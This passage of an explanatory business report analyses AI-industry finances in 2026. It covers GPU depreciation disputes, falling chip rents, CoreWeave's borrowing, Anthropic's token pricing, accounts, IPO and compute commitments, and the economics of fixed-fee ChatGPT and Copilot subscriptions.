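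The main reason is probably that CoreWeave signed many of its contracts when rents were lower. Long contracts protect it if rents fall, but also stop it from charging more when they rise. Its chips are also older on average, and some of its power may not be earning rent yet.

### The dispute over how long a chip lasts

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the technology companies of overstating their profits. He wrote on X that they were understating depreciation by assuming their chips would last too long. He argued that Nvidia's products have a cycle of two to three years, so companies should not be lengthening the useful lives they assume in their accounts. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

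A chip can lose value while it still works. A newer chip can produce more tokens from the same electricity, so customers will pay less for the old one. If power is scarce, the owner may even be better off replacing a working chip with a new one.

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers assume useful lives of four to six years because that is how long the chips stay in service. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said its older chips were still fully booked. He also said that CoreWeave had rented a batch of H100s, a model Nvidia launched in 2022, to a new customer at 95 per cent of the original price after the previous contract ended.

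Companies with similar equipment estimate its useful life differently. CoreWeave and Alphabet use six years for servers. At the start of 2025, Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly.

Whether CoreWeave reports an operating profit depends on how long it assumes its equipment will last. Assuming four years instead of six would increase depreciation by half, which would have added roughly $700 million of costs in the June quarter. CoreWeave has bought more equipment since, so depreciation in the September quarter was presumably at least as high. With a four-year life, that quarter's $207 million operating profit would have been a loss of about $490 million.

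Its loan payments would have been the same either way. But Burry's accusation matters to lenders too, because a company that overestimates the life of its chips will also overestimate what it can sell or rent them for when a contract ends.

### Rents in 2026, before the fall

If old chips were losing their value quickly, their rents should have fallen in 2026. For most of the year they rose.

The investor Gavin Baker said in the summer that GPU rents had risen by 50 to 60 per cent. He gave the example of a start-up that had rented Blackwell chips, Nvidia's recent generation, for about $2 an hour and expected to pay nearly $4 when it renewed seven months later, according to 龙 in *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker谈AI暴跌*. That would be a rise of almost 100 per cent, well above the range he gave. In August, CoreWeave's CEO, Michael Intrator, called the company's capacity "sold out", Gerut (2026) reported in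 *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*.

Even the four-year-old H100 was getting more expensive to rent. An index of completed rentals put the price at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, up 4.6 per cent from 30 days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A survey of advertised prices in the same week gave a median of $3.53. The index gives more weight to large rentals, while the survey covers 36 list prices from 34 providers, so comparing the index for September with the survey for October would exaggerate the price rise.

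The October rent of $2.74 an hour allows a rough test of the six-year life. After four years, a $50,000 chip still has a value of $16,667 in the owner's accounts. If customers rent it 80 per cent of the time for two more years, it has to earn $1.19 an hour to cover that value and about $1.05 for running costs at CoreWeave's level, or $2.24 in total. So in October a typical H100 was worth at least what a six-year schedule implied. The rent could have fallen about 18 per cent and still covered that total, but this is a small margin because the October rent was the result of a shortage.

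Burry's argument about scarce power can be tested in a similar way. The price-data company Ornn put the rental price of the H200, an improved H100, at $6.53 an hour on 23 November, and that of the newer B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.07. The H200 earned 72 per cent as much as the B200 and is rated to use 70 per cent as much power. The two chips therefore earned about the same per unit of power, so an owner short of electricity would have gained almost nothing by replacing an H200 with a B200, even if the B200 had been free.

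This is good evidence that the chips companies bought in 2022 and 2023 last longer than two or three years. It is weaker evidence about the far larger number they bought in 2025 and 2026, because the supply of chips may be much greater by the time those are four years old, in 2029 or 2030.

### Three weeks in November

By 23 November, the Ornn index for the B200 had fallen 8.8 per cent from its 8 November peak, and the index for the H200 had fallen 16 per cent from its 11 November peak. The index for the B300, the newest of the three chips, had fallen 24 per cent since mid-October, to $10.87. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

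That week SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, told its clients, "we are starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown" (quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*). Its report is the source of the claims that SpaceX had cut its rents and that Anthropic was giving up 50,000 chips. SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, reposted a detailed account of the report by Cailianshe, a Chinese financial news service. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) repeated both claims but also relied on SemiAnalysis, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

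According to SemiAnalysis, SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about that much. The cut therefore removed the premium that small customers had paid because chips were scarce, and the largest customers got no discount.

Musk answered on 28 November that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer, but rising for large clusters with fast connections between the chips, and that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was going up (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). This is compatible with what SemiAnalysis found. But SpaceX's average is a poor guide to market rents, because it also rises when the company adds newer, more expensive chips or stops renting out cheaper ones.

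The other claim is that Anthropic will not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent less than Ornn's price. Some of that discount may be for size, since Ornn's price isn't for a block of 50,000 chips. Even so, SpaceX would have little reason to advertise such a price now if it expected rental prices to recover by the new year.

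Anthropic appears to be moving to newer chips rather than running out of uses for computing power. At $5 an hour, the 50,000 chips would bring in about $180 million a month, or 6 per cent of the $3.1 billion that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX at full delivery. That rate is still well above the break-even rent for a $50,000 chip with a three-year life, on either set of costs in the table.

Still, supply may grow. Parekh noted that new American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, so some of those chips may go to the United States instead. JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

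The evidence on demand is mixed. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, found that its customers' spending on tokens rose by 42 per cent in July, but by only 1.5 per cent in August and September together and 1.65 per cent in October. In the week to 15 November, spending was 12 per cent higher than a month earlier. A separate weekly index showed that rents rose for the B200 (by 4.7 per cent), H100 and H200 in the week to 28 November, but fell by 5.7 per cent for the B300, according to an article linked from EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026).

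SemiAnalysis itself did not think the industry had peaked. It assumed a rent of about $12 an hour for the GB300, one of Nvidia's best chips, and expected new Blackwell projects to earn good returns. The formula supports this. If a Blackwell chip costs $100,000 installed and all its other costs are double those in the right-hand column, it breaks even over six years at $5.57 an hour, about half of what SpaceX charges. Rents would have to fall much further before the owner of a new chip lost money, but that could happen in the three or four years that remain after the first contracts expire.

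### When lenders get nervous

Smaller neoclouds are the most exposed to falling rents because they have few long contracts and often borrow against their chips to grow. When rents fall, the chips are worth less as collateral, so their owners can borrow less against them.

Lenders are rumoured to be cutting the share of a chip's cost that they will lend from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, though there is no identifiable original report of this. A cut of that size would be severe. With $1 million of its own money, a firm can buy 100 chips at $50,000 each using 80 per cent loans, but only 40 using 50 per cent loans.

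The evidence that credit has become harder to get is stronger. According to a Goldman Sachs note cited by SpaceX资讯, CoreWeave's bonds had fallen to record lows, and the finance arm of the computer maker HPE had ruled out lending to capital-intensive AI cloud start-ups. CoreWeave itself had ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular chips, so they usually want a higher interest rate. In the June quarter, CoreWeave had raised more than $10 billion from unsecured debt and convertible bonds.

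CoreWeave can still borrow against its chips and contracts and use its customers' prepayments, but it needs a great deal of new money. In the June quarter it repaid $3.9 billion of debt while its operations brought in only $0.7 billion of cash, so it was paying off old loans largely with new ones. Its customers' contracts protect it from a fall in rents for several years, but not from a rise in the interest rate on its next loan.

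## Anthropic: charging businesses by use

Anthropic is a customer in the contracts that CoreWeave and SpaceX rely on. It pays for computing power in advance, often for years, but sells access to its models to businesses that can mostly stop buying whenever they like. In 2026 its revenue grew so fast that this mismatch hardly mattered, but its largest bills are still to come.

### What a token costs

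Anthropic charges separately for the tokens a customer sends to a model (input) and the tokens the model writes back (output). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, gives these prices:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |

Output costs five times as much as input on all three. A model can process a whole question at once, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model.

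Customers pay a lower "cached" rate for input they send repeatedly, such as a long manual, because Anthropic can store the model's work on that text and reuse it. Customers who don't need an immediate answer can pay a lower "batch" rate, since Anthropic can do their work when its chips would otherwise be idle. On Anthropic's 2025 price lists, cached input cost a tenth of the normal price and batch work cost half.

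### Why coding agents use so many tokens

A question with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 1.4 cents on Opus 5.5. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code uses far more tokens. It reads a program's files, edits them, runs tests and tries again until the task is done. The model retains nothing between these steps, so the agent must resend the whole history each time.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps. The agent starts with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, including 500 that the model writes. Over the whole task, the agent sends 3.45 million tokens and the model writes only 25,000. That costs $14.30 at Opus 5.5's full price. But nearly all the input is repeated text, which caching cuts to a tenth of the price, so the task costs about $2.30 (leaving out a small charge for storing the text). That is still more than 160 times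 the price of the single question. A task with 100 steps would need 11.9 million input tokens, over three times as many, because the later steps send a longer history.

One programmer with an agent can spend as much as a large group of people asking questions. Claude Code's run rate rose from $500 million to over $2.5 billion in five months, according to the Tencent News article *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事* (陈, 2026). Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September 2026, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to over 11,900 in the same period, and Rijo reported that about 250 of them paid more than $10 million.

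Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warned that Claude Code gets expensive if a business doesn't manage its token use, and said some organisations had already cut back.

### What it costs to serve customers

Every token Anthropic sells takes some chip time, so when it charges by the token, its revenue rises with its serving costs. As long as the price per token is above the cost of the chip time, heavy users cover the extra cost of serving them, which they don't do on a fixed monthly plan.

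Revenue and serving costs need not rise at the same rate. Kahn reported that serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135 per cent from a year earlier. Revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion over the same period, so serving costs fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to about 15 cents. More efficient models, more caching and better use of the chips could all have contributed.

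If the $2.4 billion covered all the direct costs, Anthropic's gross margin would be about 85 per cent. That would be excellent, but the margin depends on how Anthropic divides its computing between customers and research. Less than a third of the computing went to customers, according to an estimate from the prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

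Press accounts disagree about the total computing bill. The prospectus put it at $8.945 billion for the half-year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Kahn wrote that computing and infrastructure for research alone cost $9.7 billion, which can't be right if the total was $8.945 billion. His figure may be the whole research budget, including salaries.

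Anthropic would soon lose customers if it stopped developing new models, so it needs to keep spending on computing for research. Revenue per dollar of all computing, which Anthropic calls "compute efficiency", is therefore a better measure of the business than revenue per dollar spent running models for customers.

### The accounts, quarter by quarter

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in just under 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, but it has done much better since.

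| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per $1 of computing | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 |

The costs and profits for January to March are the half-year totals minus the figures for April to June, and the adjusted profit for April to June is calculated from a margin of 19 per cent. Tully put the adjusted operating profit for the first half at $1.62 billion. The adjusted figures leave out pay in shares, even though it reduces existing shareholders' portion of the company.

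In the third quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went on computing. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion for computing on short-term contracts. Without the donation matching, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term contracts, which probably include its rental from SpaceX, cost "significantly more" than long ones for similar capacity. If they cost twice as much, which is only a guess, long contracts would have saved Anthropic $2.5 billion in the quarter.

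Growth also slowed, from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Price cuts explain little of this. Nolan reported that new model prices and discounts in customers' contracts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them growth would have been about 52 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and noted claims that businesses use less AI over the summer. If model quality was the main cause, a better model could quickly restore growth, but growth could fall again just as quickly.

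Despite the operating loss, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow was also positive in the first half.

SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's run rate in the second quarter came through cloud providers, which resell its models and keep a share of the revenue. According to 陈, Anthropic counts that share as a selling expense.

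### How a growing company lost $80 billion

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly five times its revenue. Its operating loss made up less than 1 per cent of that. About $72 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, and the remaining $8 billion or so also came from outside its operations.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may exchange the loan for 100 million shares, worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $30, the investor's right is worth $3 billion. The company must then value the loan at $3 billion in its accounts and record the $2 billion increase as a loss. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears and the company pays nothing. The other shareholders bear the cost, because the investor gets shares for $10 that the company could have sold for $30.

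Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, which made its notes far more valuable. A collapse in its share value would have produced a gain in the same line of the accounts. Mowshowitz wrote that the notes had in effect already been exchanged for shares. If so, Anthropic will not have to repay them in cash.

### The November listing

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It had expected to charge between $70 and $78 (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares first traded the next day, at $111.50 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

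Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had raised $93.5 billion, before fees. Of this, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Together, the two sales raised $119.5 billion, of which $117.6 billion went to Anthropic.

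Earlier reports gave smaller amounts because the size of the sale kept changing. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) gave $68 billion, based on the 825 million shares that Anthropic and its founders had first planned to sell. Oreskovic's $79.4 billion was for the 956 million shares that Anthropic then decided to sell itself, and Euronews' $81.3 billion also included the existing holders' shares. None of these totals included the 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, or the private sale to the seven companies.

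Anthropic already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing brought that to roughly $250 billion, not counting fees or anything it has earned or spent since.

### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

The press has also published several totals for Anthropic's commitments, and most of the differences come from what each one includes.

| Total | What it counts |
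|---|---|
| At least $389.9 billion | Cloud computing from Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from all the main suppliers, including the smaller firms Nscale and Lambda |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and leased equipment |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion, plus deals to lease chips |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including some Anthropic signed after September |

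Downing and Mowshowitz both gave about $800 billion. That is close to the sum of $475 billion for cloud computing and $321.4 billion for leases that Anthropic had signed by June that had not yet begun, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reported. The $895.4 billion is the best single figure because it comes from the amended prospectus of 2 November and covers every kind of contract.

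The $441 billion that Anthropic can't cancel covers only the seven contracts in Tully's count. It may also be unable to cancel much of the other $265 billion, so the total it can't cancel is probably higher.

Sacra reported that $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. That leaves about $378 billion for the 39 months from October 2027 to the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. Both annual figures are well above the $45 billion a year that would fall due if the total were spread evenly over two decades.

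These contracts would cost $116 billion a year, about three times the annual rate at which Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. To keep taking in $1.72 to $2.08 for each dollar of computing, it would need annual revenue of $200 billion to $240 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate. Revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so another tripling by 2029 is quite possible, but Anthropic told investors that it expected growth to slow.

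The listing gives Anthropic a lot of time. Even with no revenue, $250 billion would pay its committed bills until about the spring of 2029, assuming the payments are spread evenly within each period and it has no other costs. So it is unlikely to run out of money because of one bad year. It is more likely to spend several years paying for much more computing power than its customers want.

### When prices fall and the bills don't

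Anthropic's customers have committed to very little future spending by comparison. Its backlog was $13.8 billion in September, up from $10.8 billion in June. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

A fall in prices could hurt Anthropic even if every customer stayed. The following example is based on its third-quarter accounts, with token prices cut by a third and subscription prices unchanged. Subscriptions bring in about 21 per cent of revenue.

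| $ billion per quarter | Actual, rounded | Prices down a third, same use | Prices down a third, use up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage fees | 13.4 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Subscriptions | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Computing | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Other costs | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Operating loss | 0.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 |

Cutting prices by a third would make the quarterly loss more than eight times larger. Customers would have to buy 50 per cent more tokens to restore the lost revenue, and that would return the loss to its earlier size only if Anthropic could serve the extra tokens with chips it was already paying for. If serving costs are about 27 per cent of its computing bill, as in the first half, and rise in line with use, customers would have to buy about 70 per cent more tokens to return the loss to that size.

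That kind of increase is plausible for a company whose older customers increased their spending ninefold in a year. Lower prices also encourage use, since some tasks are only worth giving to an agent when tokens are cheap. But a customer that has already automated most of its coding may just spend less.

For now, Anthropic could also cut its costs within months, because about half of its third-quarter computing was on short-term contracts that it could let run out. It plans to replace that capacity with long-term contracts, which will lower its costs but make them harder to reduce if prices fall.

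### Cheaper models that anyone can run

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are one source of price pressure. A company that sells access to such a model doesn't have to recover the cost of training it. Competition can therefore push its price close to the cost of renting the chips, while Anthropic's prices also have to cover research.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and published the weights soon afterwards. The model is so large that few businesses can afford to run it themselves. 陈 reported that Moonshot therefore asked cloud providers for up to 30 per cent of the revenue, and that Amazon began offering Kimi K3 on 18 September. Many businesses had chosen Claude partly because it was already available through their cloud account, and now they can get a cheaper model there too. American companies such as Fireworks also run Kimi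 K3 on machines in the United States and keep no customer data, so customers can use it without sending anything to China.

A customer can use Claude alongside a cheaper model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a task costs $1 on Opus 5.5 and 10 cents on an open-weight model that gets 65 per cent of tasks right. The customer tries the cheaper model on everything and sends only the 35 per cent it gets wrong to Opus. The average cost falls to 45 cents per task, and Anthropic gets 35 cents of that instead of $1. This works only if the customer can tell when the cheaper model has failed. Automated tests often catch mistakes in coding, but mistakes in legal advice would be harder to detect. The tasks left for Opus would also tend to be harder and need more tokens.

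The threat to switch can be enough to get a discount. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) argued that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price." This seems plausible for simple tasks, though the clearest examples of Anthropic losing business involve OpenAI, which doesn't publish the weights of its best models. OpenAI halved its prices with GPT-6 in September. Parekh, citing The Information, wrote that the software company Rippling had moved its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI, and that OpenAI had given discounts to the coding platform Replit and an American bank.

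Individual developers were the fastest to switch from Anthropic to OpenAI. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, they spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic in the week of 7 September for the first time in two and a half years. Large companies take longer to switch because they have to repeat security checks and rebuild their systems. Ramp found that 43.8 per cent of the American businesses it tracked were still paying Anthropic, while 39.8 per cent were paying OpenAI.

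Chen also reported that the price businesses actually paid had fallen from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68. That 41 per cent drop probably overstates how far competition has cut prices. The 50-step coding task above costs about $0.66 per million tokens, because most of its input is cached, while the single question costs more than $9 per million. The average price therefore falls as agents do more of the work, even if list prices don't change. Anthropic did cut some list prices, though. Opus 5.5 costs 20 per cent less than the model before it.

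Some of Anthropic's largest customers are also its competitors. The coding tool Cursor resells Claude, competes with Claude Code and has built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one would noticeably reduce its revenue.

### Discounts for a promise

Anthropic has responded by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts* also described discounts on newer products, as Anthropic tries to repeat its success in coding elsewhere.

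Suppose a customer spends $10 million a year and can leave at any time. Anthropic offers it a 20 per cent discount if it promises to pay at least $8 million a year for three years. The contract guarantees Anthropic $24 million. Without it, Anthropic gets $30 million if the customer stays and $10 million if it leaves after a year. On average, the contract brings in more if the chance of the customer leaving is above 30 per cent. The contract is also useful when the chance is lower, because Anthropic has to pay its own suppliers whether or not the customer stays.

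The discount costs Anthropic more if the customer would have used much more anyway, since it then applies to all the growth. Customers who expect to grow are probably also the most willing to sign, because the minimum costs them nothing. These contracts have hardly changed Anthropic's position so far. Its backlog grew by $3 billion in the third quarter, while its commitments to suppliers were almost 300 times that increase.

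### Buying chips instead of renting them

Anthropic has so far rented nearly all its computing power. It now plans dedicated data centres of its own, under the name Anthropic Direct (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Tully explained that in some cases it will buy the chips and install them in buildings that other companies operate. Chips and other equipment make up about 80 per cent of a data centre's cost, so buying them is a big change for Anthropic.

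Buying chips removes the cloud provider's profit from the price. Suppose a set of chips costs $20 billion and lasts five years, and renting the same chips would cost $6 billion a year. Buying saves $10 billion over the five years, before interest. But instead of $6 billion, Anthropic would pay $20 billion in the first year, three times the cash its operations brought in during the first nine months of 2026. Its free cash flow would turn negative, as Amazon's has. If the chips lost their value after three years, Anthropic would have paid $20 billion for computing it could have rented for $18 billion.

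Anthropic may eventually design chips too. Sacra cited a report that 15 people there were working on a custom chip with Claude's help, but a team that small is unlikely to reduce the company's bills for several years.

Most of the new capacity will still come through leases. Global Data Center Hub reported that some of Anthropic's power contracts last 20 years, while its chip leases last five. To use the electricity it has promised to buy, Anthropic will have to fill its data centres with new chips about three more times.

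## ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot: fixed monthly fees for a cost that varies

Anthropic's business customers mostly pay more when they use more, but a ChatGPT subscriber pays the same fee whether they ask three questions a month or run an agent all day. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, also began with a fixed fee. OpenAI and Microsoft both kept their fixed fees in 2026, but added limits and extra charges for heavy use.

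### Why fixed fees suit ordinary software

A company that sells a word processor spends a lot on developing it, but one more user costs almost nothing. If a light user costs 50 cents a month in storage and support and a heavy user costs $1, a $10 monthly subscription makes money on both. The seller can therefore promise unlimited use without worrying about how many heavy users sign up.

A language model uses chip time for every answer, and some requests need far more than others. At Anthropic's list prices, nine of the 50-step coding tasks described earlier would use more than $20 worth of tokens, so a subscriber paying $20 a month could use that much in a day. The seller's cost is lower than the list price, but it still rises with every task.

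### What ChatGPT charges and how many people pay

ChatGPT has a free version and several paid plans for individuals:

| Plan | Price per month | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Go | $8 at its US launch in January 2026 | Shows ads |
| Plus | $20 | More use of advanced tools |
| Pro 100 | $100 | More use than Plus |
| Pro 200 | $200 | More use than Pro 100; fastest mode for one model, in Codex only |
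| Pro 500 | $500 | Most use; fastest mode for more models |

The Pro prices come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. These plans differ mostly in how much subscribers can use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. Employers can also buy seats for their staff.

ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers at the start of December 2026 and about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), so about one user in twelve paid.

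The number of subscribers has grown by roughly 70 per cent in the nine months since February. It appears to have doubled because the February figure of 50 million covered only individuals, while the new one includes business seats. OpenAI also had over 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which brings that month's total to about 59 million. The share of weekly users who paid rose from about 6.6 to 8.3 per cent.

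No firm recent figure exists for what these subscribers pay in total. If all 100 million paid $8 a month, OpenAI would receive $9.6 billion a year, and at $20 a month, $24 billion. The true figure is probably between the two, since some pay for Pro but many are on Go, which costs less in poorer countries.

In late 2024, OpenAI's finance chief said that consumers brought in about 75 per cent of the company's revenue. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025. If the consumer share was still 75 per cent that year, consumers paid about $9.8 billion.

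### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft sells Copilot by the seat. An employer pays a monthly fee for each employee who has it, on top of the fee for Word, Excel and the rest. Microsoft launched it in 2023 at $30 a seat and added a version for small businesses in December 2025 at $21.

In January 2026, Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats and more than 450 million paid business seats for its office software, so about 3.3 per cent of the office seats had Copilot. In July, MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) stated that Copilot "grew 20 million paid users last quarter". The 20 million was probably the total number of paid users, because a gain of that size in three months would be more than Microsoft had sold in over two years.

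A total of 20 million would be 4.4 per cent of office seats. At $30 a month each, they would bring in $7.2 billion a year, or $1.8 billion a quarter, about a twentieth of Azure's revenue. The actual amount is probably lower, since large customers usually negotiate discounts. If 20 million was the increase rather than the total, the share would be about 8 per cent.

A fixed fee is safer for the seller when the customer is an employer. An employer that buys 1,000 seats pays for employees who hardly open Copilot as well as those who use it heavily, whereas an individual who hardly opened it would be more likely to cancel.

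### Ten heavy users among a hundred

If 100 subscribers each pay $20 a month, the seller receives $2,000. If 90 of them cost $5 each to serve and the other ten cost $150 each, the seller spends $450 on the light users and $1,500 on the heavy ones, which leaves $50.

Then the heavy users start using agents, and the cost of serving each one rises to $200 a month. The seller now spends $2,450 a month and loses $450, although 90 per cent of its subscribers are as profitable as before. It avoids a loss only if each heavy user costs $155 or less.

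More subscribers don't help if the mix stays the same. With a million subscribers, the seller would lose $4.5 million a month.

A fixed fee can also raise the share of heavy users among subscribers, because it is the best bargain for people who plan to use the model most. Once they have subscribed, an extra task costs them nothing, so they have little reason to choose a model that is cheaper to run or stop an agent that is making no progress.

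OpenAI had this problem with its first expensive plan, ChatGPT Pro, which it launched in December 2024 at $200 a month with unlimited access to its most powerful models (Fortune, 2024). A month later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI was losing money on the plan because people used it much more than the company had expected. Pro cost ten times as much as Plus, but it mainly attracted people who wanted to use ChatGPT a great deal.

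Claude subscribers can be just as expensive. In *The AI free lunch is almost over*, Danjou described using Claude tokens worth over $8,000 at Anthropic's per-token prices in one month on a $200 plan. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers per dollar of revenue. At that rate, Danjou's use cost the company about $1,200, or $1,000 more than the fee. If an ordinary subscriber to the same plan costs $50 to serve, it takes about seven of them to cover the difference.

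### Caps, cheaper models and dearer plans

The seller in the example has several ways to stop losing money. In the table, each heavy user wants service that costs $200 a month to provide.

| What the seller does | Revenue | Cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 | $2,450 | −$450 |
| Moves half of the heavy users' work to a model that costs a fifth as much | $2,000 | $1,650 | +$350 |
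| Caps each subscriber's use at a cost of $60 | $2,000 | $1,050 | +$950 |
| Adds a $200 plan with a higher cap, which four heavy users buy | $2,720 | $1,610 | +$1,110 |
| Keeps the $60 cap, but four heavy users pay $1.50 for each further $1 of cost | $2,840 | $1,610 | +$1,230 |

These results assume that nobody cancels. Even with the cap, the seller loses $40 a month on each heavy user and earns $15 on each light one. If the cap made all ten heavy users leave, the seller's profit would rise further, to $1,350.

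Anthropic announced weekly caps on Claude subscriptions in July 2025, and expected them to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers. In April 2026, it also stopped subscribers from using their plans with other companies' agent programs, such as OpenClaw. It gave them less than 24 hours' notice, according to The Financial Engineer's *The April every AI plan broke*. An agent can work through the night, so it can reach a cap that a person typing questions would rarely reach.

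OpenAI bans Pro subscribers from sharing accounts or reselling access. Sharing an account would increase its usage much as an agent does, since five light users can together use as much as one heavy user while paying a single fee.

Competition, however, can lead companies to raise usage limits. The State of AI reported that Anthropic later raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 per cent until 13 July in response to a free trial from OpenAI.

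Choosing a cheaper model automatically is less visible to customers than a cap, but they still notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began automatically choosing between a quick model and a slower one that reasons at length. Many subscribers complained, largely because they had lost older models they liked, and within days OpenAI let paying users choose models again.

*Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a related choice. A seller sets a default amount of reasoning for each answer, and the user can accept it, change it or leave. The default affects how much reasoning people use only if they value not having to change it. Users in the model pay by the token, but the result suggests a problem for fixed-fee plans too. A low default saves money on casual users, but the heavy users who cause the losses are probably the most willing to change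 it.

OpenAI met the most effective resistance on its more expensive plans. When it introduced the $100 plan in April 2026, Plus cost $20, Pro 100 gave five times the Plus limits, and Pro 200 gave 20 times, according to a post in *Introducing New $100/month Pro Tier*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Subscribers who used their full limits therefore paid $20 for each Plus allowance of use on Plus or Pro 100, but $10 on Pro 200.

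Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, reported that on 29 September OpenAI announced the $500 plan and said that from 30 October it would halve the amount Pro 200 subscribers could use. The price would stay at $200. If the 20-times limit still applied then, halving it would have removed the discount for heavy use. Subscribers who needed the old amount would have had to pay $500 or buy extra credits.

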